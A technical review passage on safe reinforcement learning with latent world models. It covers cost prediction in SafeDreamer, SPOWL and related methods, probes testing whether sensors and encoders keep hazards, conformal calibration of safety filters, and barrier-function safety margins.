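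In the image-based tasks, Huang and colleagues usually set the cost threshold to 2 instead of 0. The model could estimate a cost slightly above zero even in a completely safe state, so with a threshold of 0 the planner might have found no acceptable action sequence.

SPOWL came two years later and works without reconstruction. It trains the latent on both immediate cost and cost value. It plans three steps ahead and uses the planned action only if that action's estimated reward value is no lower than that of the trained policy's action and its estimated cost value is no higher. The table shows reward and cost per episode after 5 million steps for three systems, all of which received numerical sensor readings instead of images. TD-MPC2, the planner that SPOWL extends, ignores costs.

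| Task | SPOWL: reward, cost | TD-MPC2: reward, cost | SafeDreamer: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 26.9, 1.5 | 27.5, 52.3 | 12.0, 10.3 |
| Point robot, goals with more obstacles | 13.7, 4.8 | 27.4, 179.0 | 5.2, 0 |
| Point robot, buttons | 10.0, 5.4 | 33.4, 103.3 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Doggo robot, goals | 19.0, 0.3 | 27.9, 72.6 | 1.1, 0 |

In the first task, SPOWL removed 97% of the cost and lost 2% of the reward. In the second, it lost half the reward. A planner with a perfect model would also give up reward to avoid more obstacles, so this loss doesn't show that the cost terms damaged the reward predictions. To detect damage, a developer would have to compare the accuracy of the reward predictions with and without the cost terms.

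Huang and colleagues found that the reconstruction loss and the size of the latent greatly affected how well SafeDreamer reduced costs. In SPOWL, however, adding a reconstruction loss did not improve safety and significantly lowered the reward. The type of observation may explain the difference. SPOWL's readings already include distances to nearby objects, whereas an image encoder has to learn to find those objects, and reconstruction may help it do so.

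SPOWL averages the outputs of five cost-value heads to calculate its training targets. Using the lowest output led to dangerous violations, and using the highest made the system too cautious and reduced the quality of its solutions. For reward values, SPOWL keeps TD-MPC2's rule of taking the lower of two estimates. Applying that rule to costs would be a mistake, because a low estimate is cautious for a reward but optimistic for a cost.

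### Predicting failure with a given simulator

A developer whose constraint limits the probability of failure can train a head to predict that probability directly. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) does this for problems in which the system can't observe the true state and instead keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible states. Its network outputs the value, the probabilities of the next actions and the probability of failure. The failure label for a step is 1 if the run fails at that step or later, and 0 otherwise. The cross-entropy between this label and the predicted probability is added to the losses for value and actions.

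These labels come from complete runs, so unlike SPOWL's targets, they can't inherit errors from the network's own estimates. But a single 0 or 1 is a noisy estimate of a small probability, and it applies only to the policy that produced the run.

During a tree search, the system combines the probability $p$ of failing now with the network's estimate $p'$ of failing later:

$$p + (1-p)\,p'$$

If $p$ is 0.01 and $p'$ is 0.05, the total is 0.0595. The method can also discount the second term. The search picks actions whose estimated failure probability stays below a threshold, and it adjusts that threshold as it runs.

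Moss and colleagues tested the method on a localisation task, aircraft collision avoidance and underground carbon dioxide storage. They report that it can reach a target level of safety without tuning a penalty in the reward. However, the search uses a simulator that the developer supplies, so the results don't show whether a failure head would work with learned transitions.

The network receives only the belief's mean and standard deviation, which causes the same problem as a frozen latent. Suppose one belief places an aircraft exactly 1 unit to the left or right of a hazard, with equal probability, and another is a normal distribution centred on the hazard with a standard deviation of 1. The network gets the same input for both, but the chance of being within half a unit of the hazard is 0 under the first belief and 38% under the second. The search calculates the immediate risk from the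 full belief, so only the estimate of later failure has this limitation.

### What the cost gradient contributes

CA-MAMBA, like SafeDreamer, reconstructs observations and uses the immediate-cost loss to train the latent. It freezes the world model when training its cost-value head. Shmueli and Shperberg argue that without a cost head, nothing trains the latent to encode cost. This is probably too strong when the observations show the hazard, because reconstruction also trains the latent to encode the hazard.

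The system as a whole learns quickly. After 100,000 interactions in StarCraft, it had lower costs than both constrained methods without a world model in 23 of 24 combinations of battle and cost limit, and it won more often in 22. But it never met a limit of zero casualties, and it met 5 of the 12 looser limits. On the three robot tasks, it earned 2.8 to 12 times as much reward as those two methods after a million interactions, and its final average cost was below the limit of 25. On one task, though, its cost had reached 83 earlier in training.

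One experiment tested whether the model's cost predictions helped the policy. In the eight-against-eight battle, a policy that ignored them lost 5.28 units per battle on average and won 63% of the time. A policy trained to give predicted cost and reward equal weight lost 1.75 units and won 97% of the time. The world model had a cost head in both cases, so the comparison shows that using the predictions helps, but it doesn't test whether the cost gradient improved the latent.

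In another experiment, Shmueli and Shperberg removed the cost-value head and the multiplier together. The full system had two to three fewer casualties than the version without them in one battle, and about one fewer in another. Removing both also changes what the policy optimises, so the experiment can't isolate the effect on the latent. Comparisons between SafeDreamer and DreamerV3, or between SPOWL and TD-MPC2, have the same problem because the planner or policy changes along with the model.

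A direct test would be to train two copies of a model with the same heads, weights and data, but apply the stop-gradient operator before the cost heads in only one. The developer would then compare how accurately each copy predicts costs and rewards several steps ahead. In a third copy, the cost gradient could train the encoder but not the dynamics function, which would show whether the model loses a hazard when it encodes the observation or when it predicts the next latent. All the copies should train on the same fixed recordings, because if each collected its own data, a safer copy would record fewer collisions, and the data would differ as well as the gradients.

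## Testing whether a trained model has kept the hazard

When costs are rare, a model can have a low cost loss without having kept the hazard, so a developer needs to test for the hazard directly. It makes sense to test the sensors first, then the encoder, then the predictions, because a later stage can't restore information that an earlier one has lost.

### Whether the sensors reveal the hazard

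In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied a robot arm that holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift it before the wax gets hotter than 72°C. A colour camera shows some signs of melting, but only an infrared camera shows the temperature. They trained one safety filter on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, and ran each 20 times with a task policy that leaves the pan where it is. The filter with infrared lifted the pan every time. The colour-only filter let the wax overheat in 85% of trials.

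To detect this kind of problem in advance, they estimate how much an observation $X$ reveals about the safety label $Y$, which is either "safe" or "unsafe". The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the observation, and the mutual information $I(Y;X)$ is the amount by which the observation reduces it. Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier, called a probe, on the encoder's output and use the bound

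$$I(Y;X) \ge H(Y) - \text{CE}$$

where CE is the probe's average cross-entropy. Dividing the right-hand side by $H(Y)$ gives a score of 1 for an observation that settles the label, and 0 if the probe does no better than the base rate. In the wax task, colour images scored 0.221 and infrared images 0.801. The probe's plain accuracy was 87% for colour and 97% for infrared, which makes the colour camera look much better than it is.

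Because the score is a lower bound, a low value doesn't prove that the sensor misses the hazard. The linear probe may be too simple, or the encoder may have dropped the information. To check, a developer can train a larger network directly on the raw observations. If that network also fails with plenty of data, the sensor probably does miss the hazard.

In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle heats up inside a hot region but looks burnt in colour images only after it leaves. The filter given only colour images learned to keep the vehicle in the hot region, where the images never show a failure. The filter given infrared images drove the vehicle out before it overheated.

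### Hazards that become visible too late

An observation can reveal a failure after it happens without giving any warning beforehand. In Kim and colleagues' other experiment, a robot arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or filled with rice, and must not spill any. Colour images score 0.962 because spilled rice is easy to see, but they don't show whether an upright bottle contains rice, which a touch sensor on the gripper helps detect.

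In 50 trials with a full bottle and no filter, the colour-only world model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch made this mistake only once.

A rollout test can measure such errors on recorded data. The developer gives the model a few steps of history and the recorded actions, has it predict ahead without further observations, and compares the predicted safety labels with the real ones. Over 16 steps in the wax task, the colour-only model had an F1 score of 0.899 and the model with infrared 0.986. These scores treat "safe" as the class to detect. Recalculated for "unsafe" from the published error rates, they are about 0.50 and 0.87, which makes the colour-only model's weakness much clearer. That model raised far more false alarms, but both models missed about a fifth of the unsafe samples.

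In the rice task, the two models had almost the same F1 scores (0.988 and 0.991), although they had performed very differently in the trials with a full bottle. Most recorded samples were evidently easy for both models. On the samples where they disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time. A developer should therefore also compute a separate score for the last few steps before each hazard.

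Kim and colleagues tried a different remedy for each task. For the wax, they kept the colour-only input but trained the world model to reconstruct the infrared image as well. The new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but its information score was still only 0.15 because the extra training adds no information to the input. The filter had learned that lifting the pan helps, but it couldn't detect when lifting was needed. It acted earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared input.

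For the rice, they used 50 recorded spills to choose a stricter threshold for each filter, aiming to allow at most 12% of spills. Both filters then let the arm spill in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, the filter with touch allowed pouring in 60% of trials and the colour-only filter in 18%. The stricter threshold made up for the colour-only filter's lack of touch information by refusing many harmless pours.

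### Whether the encoder dropped the hazard

If the observation reveals the hazard, the next step is to check the encoder. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) point out in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that a filter that receives only the latent and the proposed action must make the same decision about the same action in any two states that share a latent. If the action is safe in one state and hazardous in the other, every such filter is wrong about one of them. A second encoder may be able to separate the two states, but only if their observations differ.

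In practice, two recorded images almost never produce exactly the same latent. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latents and similar actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard, meaning a transition with an unsafe outcome. Suppose the data fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0 |
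| B | 300 | 5 |
| C | 100 | 45 |

Cells B and C contain 400 of the 1,000 safe transitions, so the overlap is 40%.

The overlap is also the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter with one decision per cell can refuse if it accepts no recorded hazard. Such a filter has to refuse every cell that contains a hazard, along with all the safe transitions in it, and it doesn't need to refuse any others. If the developer lets the filter accept cell B, the share of safe transitions refused falls to 10%, but the filter misses 5 of the 50 hazards (10%).

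The result depends on the size of the cells. The overlap is 100% if one cell holds all the transitions and the data contain at least one hazard, and 0% if each transition has its own cell. Two latents can therefore be compared only on the same data and with the same number of cells. The minimum doesn't apply to a classifier that uses the exact latent, because such a classifier can separate transitions within a cell.

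### Three latents in a maze

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three latents that differ in where safety labels enter training. The planner latent comes from a world model trained without safety labels. The jointly trained latent comes from the same model with a label-prediction term added to its loss. The safety latent comes from a separate encoder trained only on the labels.

The task is to push a ball through a simulated U-shaped maze in which a block appears at a random position. All the encoders receive the ball's position and velocity along with camera images, and only the images show the block. Each action consists of five pushes, and the backup policy brakes the ball. Any contact with the block or a wall, whether in the course of the five pushes or in the braking that follows, makes the action a hazard.

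The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions. To measure the overlap, Mootz and colleagues divided each latent into 100 cells and the actions into nine groups. They trained the same kind of small classifier on each latent and set its threshold to accept about 2% of hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so the same action is hazardous in one and safe in the other.

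| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs the filter told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The planner latent had lost the block. The safety encoder could detect the block in the same images, so the fault lay with the planner's encoder and not the camera. The filter on the planner latent still met its 2% target overall because it could predict wall collisions from the ball's position and velocity. A developer who looked only at the total would have missed the filter's poor performance on the block.

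Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The filter on the safety latent reduced these rates to 6% and 1%. The other two filters allowed even fewer wall contacts, largely because they often stopped the ball from making progress.

The safety latent also had the lowest overlap when the number of cells was 50 or 200 instead of 100. But these results come from one environment and one world model, with a single training run each for the planner latent and the jointly trained latent. The label loss in joint training had a weight of one, and a higher weight might have preserved information about the block. Refusal rates also depend on more than the information a classifier receives. A classifier that received the full state, including the block's position, refused 26% of safe actions,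 more than the classifier on the safety latent.

Comparing scene pairs is probably the easiest of these tests to copy. A developer with a simulator can move one obstacle, measure how far the latent moves, and divide that by the typical distance between the latents of unrelated scenes. In the maze, this ratio was about 0.00001 for the planner latent, 0.01 for the jointly trained latent and 0.9 for the safety latent.

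### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

The rice and maze experiments both set the filter's threshold by conformal calibration. The developer collects $n$ hazards that played no part in training, and has the classifier give each a score, with higher scores meaning more danger. If $\delta$ is the permitted miss rate, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these scores, where

$$k = \lfloor \delta (n+1) \rfloor$$

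and the brackets mean rounding down. The filter refuses every action that scores at or above the threshold. In the maze, $n$ was 598 and $\delta$ was 0.02, so $k$ was 11.

If a new hazard comes from the same source as the other $n$, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$ scores. It therefore falls below the threshold with probability at most $k/(n+1)$, which is no more than $\delta$. The method needs at least $1/\delta - 1$ hazards, or 49 for a miss rate of 2% and 999 for 0.1%.

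This argument doesn't depend on the latent. Even a classifier that outputs random numbers would give a filter that accepts at most 2% of hazards. But that filter would also refuse about 98% of safe actions, because the classifier's scores don't separate them from hazards. The latent and the classifier determine how many safe actions the filter refuses, and calibration doesn't limit that number.

The guarantee applies to one new hazard at a time, so the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of hazardous actions the task policy proposes. It is also an average over all kinds of hazard, so a developer who needs a 2% limit for the block has to calibrate on block hazards alone. A refusal is safe only if the backup policy works. Mootz and colleagues checked 2,500 braking runs in the maze, and the ball always stopped without a later contact.

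The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the order of the calibration hazards and the new hazard carries no information. This assumption fails if the robot moves to a building with different hazards, or if the developer retrains the classifier on the calibration data. Hazards from the same episode tend to resemble each other, so Mootz and colleagues took only one per episode.

A planner can also break the assumption. The maze calibration used random actions, whereas the planner proposes actions that lead towards a goal. The filter on the safety latent still worked well with this planner, but the 2% guarantee doesn't formally cover this case, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to future work. A planner that searches for actions the filter will accept would be an even harder case.

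### Safety margins for barrier functions

Some engineers want a certificate for every state in a region instead of a limit on the share of missed hazards. They often use a barrier function $\varphi$, which gives each latent $z$ a number that is zero or above in the region the system must not leave. The controller has to ensure that

$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, \varphi$$

for some rate $\alpha > 0$. The closer $\varphi$ gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so in a perfect model it never becomes negative.

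Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out how much room an imperfect model needs. Let $\gamma$ be the largest gap between the true motion of the latent and the motion that the model predicts (not the discount factor here), and let $L$ be the steepest slope of $\varphi$. In the real system, the condition weakens to

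$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, \varphi - L\gamma$$

When $\varphi$ reaches $-L\gamma/\alpha$, the right-hand side is zero, so $\varphi$ can't fall any further. The real system can therefore leave the intended region by at most $L\gamma/\alpha$, and the developer has to keep at least this much distance between the region and any unsafe latent.

In their example, two vehicles must stay at least 4.5 units apart, and the unmodelled disturbance is at most 1. With $L = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, the margin is 0.5, so the controller enforces a minimum distance of 5. In simulation, the controlled vehicle reached its goal safely, even though the disturbance always pushed the vehicles towards each other.

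Under the theorem, a latent is safe only if no unsafe state maps to it. This definition allows for an encoder that loses information, but it may leave very few latents to certify as safe. If every latent in a road model could represent either a clear road or a flooded one, no latent would be safe.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, measure this loss separately. Let $h(x)$ be the true safety margin of state $x$, negative if the state is unsafe. All the states that share a latent form its fiber, and the developer picks one of them, $x_z$, as a reference. The fiber defect is

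$$D(z) = \sup_x \left[h(x_z) - h(x)\right]$$

over all the states on the fiber that the system can reach. It is the largest amount by which the true margin can fall below the reference without any change in the latent. If $\varphi(z)$ is no higher than $h(x_z)$, the true margin is at least $\varphi(z) - D(z)$.

Suppose the state consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the encoder keeps only $x_1$, and the true margin is $1 - x_1 - 0.5x_2$. With $x_1 = 0.5$, the barrier $1 - x_1$ is 0.5. If $x_2$ can be as high as 0.8, the defect relative to a reference state with $x_2 = 0$ can reach 0.4, which leaves a guaranteed margin of 0.1. A complete certificate must allow for both the largest fiber defect and the model-error margin $L\gamma/\alpha$.

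If the hidden quantity can grow without limit, no margin is large enough. Mootz and colleagues show this with a pole balanced on a moving cart and an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed. Two simulated runs have the same latent at every moment, but one cart leaves the track after 1.8 seconds and the other at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds. A model can predict this latent perfectly, but no monitor that receives only the latent and the control input can distinguish the runs.

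They also trained 60 small encoders on the cart and pole, half of them with an extra loss for recovering the cart's position. The extra loss reduced the median estimated defect from 0.803 to 0.032, on a scale where the safest state has a margin of 1. Model error did not fall with the defect, and was slightly higher on average for the encoders with the extra loss. With the two margins subtracted, 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra loss still had a region that the barrier could certify if the estimates were exact, compared with none of the 29 usable encoders without it.

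Nearly all the encoders kept the cart on the track, with or without the extra loss, so the defect measures what a developer could prove rather than how well the system behaves. Estimating it also requires the true physical state, which developers of image-based models often lack. The overlap is a weaker tool, but it needs only labelled transitions.

### Comparing predicted and realised cost

A latent can contain the hazard even if the dynamics function fails to predict it. The most direct way to test the whole model is to run the same policy in the model and in the environment and compare the total costs.

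A developer could adapt the experiments on MuZero by He and colleagues by replacing rewards with costs. The researchers warn against comparing errors from different stages of training, because the starting states differed. The developer should therefore use the same starting states for every policy.

The test should include policies that the planner would not choose, because the planner's choice alone can't show whether the model rejects good policies or whether it responds to the hazard at all. Useful additions are the backup policy, a slow and careful policy, earlier versions of the task policy, a policy trained elsewhere, and one that deliberately heads for the hazard. The last should be run in a simulator, or on a real robot with something harmless in place of the hazard. The test also needs enough runs. If a policy fails 5% of the time, the standard error over 400 runs is about 1.1 percentage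 points, so a gap of 2 points could be chance.

Published tests of this kind mostly compare success rates instead of constraint costs, and they use models that predict video, but they still indicate what to check. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a world model used to evaluate policies should preserve the policies' ranking, success rates and risk profile. A correct ranking does not ensure that the model correctly identifies which policies meet a budget. Suppose two policies have true costs of 0.04 and 0.08, the model predicts 0.01 and 0.03, and the budget is 0.05. The model ranks the policies correctly but accepts the second, whose true cost is well over the budget.

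*PrimeSim* (2026) reports how its model ranked eight robot policies and how large its errors were. Each policy ran from the same 300 starting states. The PrimeSim model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. A reference model had a rank correlation of 0.90 but underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points.

The baseline models in *DreamTrue* (2026) made the opposite error, overestimating the success of policies that mostly fail, because their predicted videos showed failed grasps as successful. This is more dangerous for a safety constraint because it makes the worst policies look better than they are.

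A model can also predict a policy's success rate accurately but misrepresent how the policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared how robot policies fail in seven world models and in the environments these models imitate. On simulated two-armed tasks, the models' average errors in the frequency of planning and execution failures ranged from 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points. Even the model that best tracked success rates was poor at predicting the task stage at which each policy tends to fail.

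Zhang and colleagues also picked pairs of similar scenes where a policy's real success rate is lower in one than in the other, for example because someone has moved a basket. In 95.2% of cases on the two-armed tasks, the models understated the size of the change. The same test works for costs. If moving an obstacle raises the real cost from 0.02 to 0.30 but the predicted cost only from 0.02 to 0.06, the model correctly predicts an increase but only a seventh of its real size.

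The pattern of errors across policies can suggest what is wrong. The causes in this table are inferences from how the models work, and more than one may apply.

| Predicted cost compared with realised cost | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Near zero for every policy | The sensors, the latent or the predicted transitions leave out the hazard |
| Nearly the same for every policy, close to the average in the data | The latent does not separate hazardous states from safe ones |
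| Too low by a similar factor for every policy | The loss underestimates large, rare costs |
| Too high by a similar factor for every policy | The developer oversampled hazards without correcting for it |
| Right for the policy that produced the data, wrong for others | The data cover too few actions |
| Right on average, too low for the planner's choices | The planner selects policies whose cost the model underestimates |
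| Right over a few steps, worse over longer runs | Errors in the predicted transitions build up |
| Right in total, but at the wrong times or places | Errors cancel out |

The developer can distinguish a faulty cost predictor from a faulty dynamics function by recording the real observations during each run, encoding them, and applying the cost predictor to the latents. If the costs are now correct, the dynamics function is at fault. If they are still wrong, the fault is in the cost predictor, the encoder or the sensors. The developer can then use scene pairs to test whether the encoder has kept the hazard.
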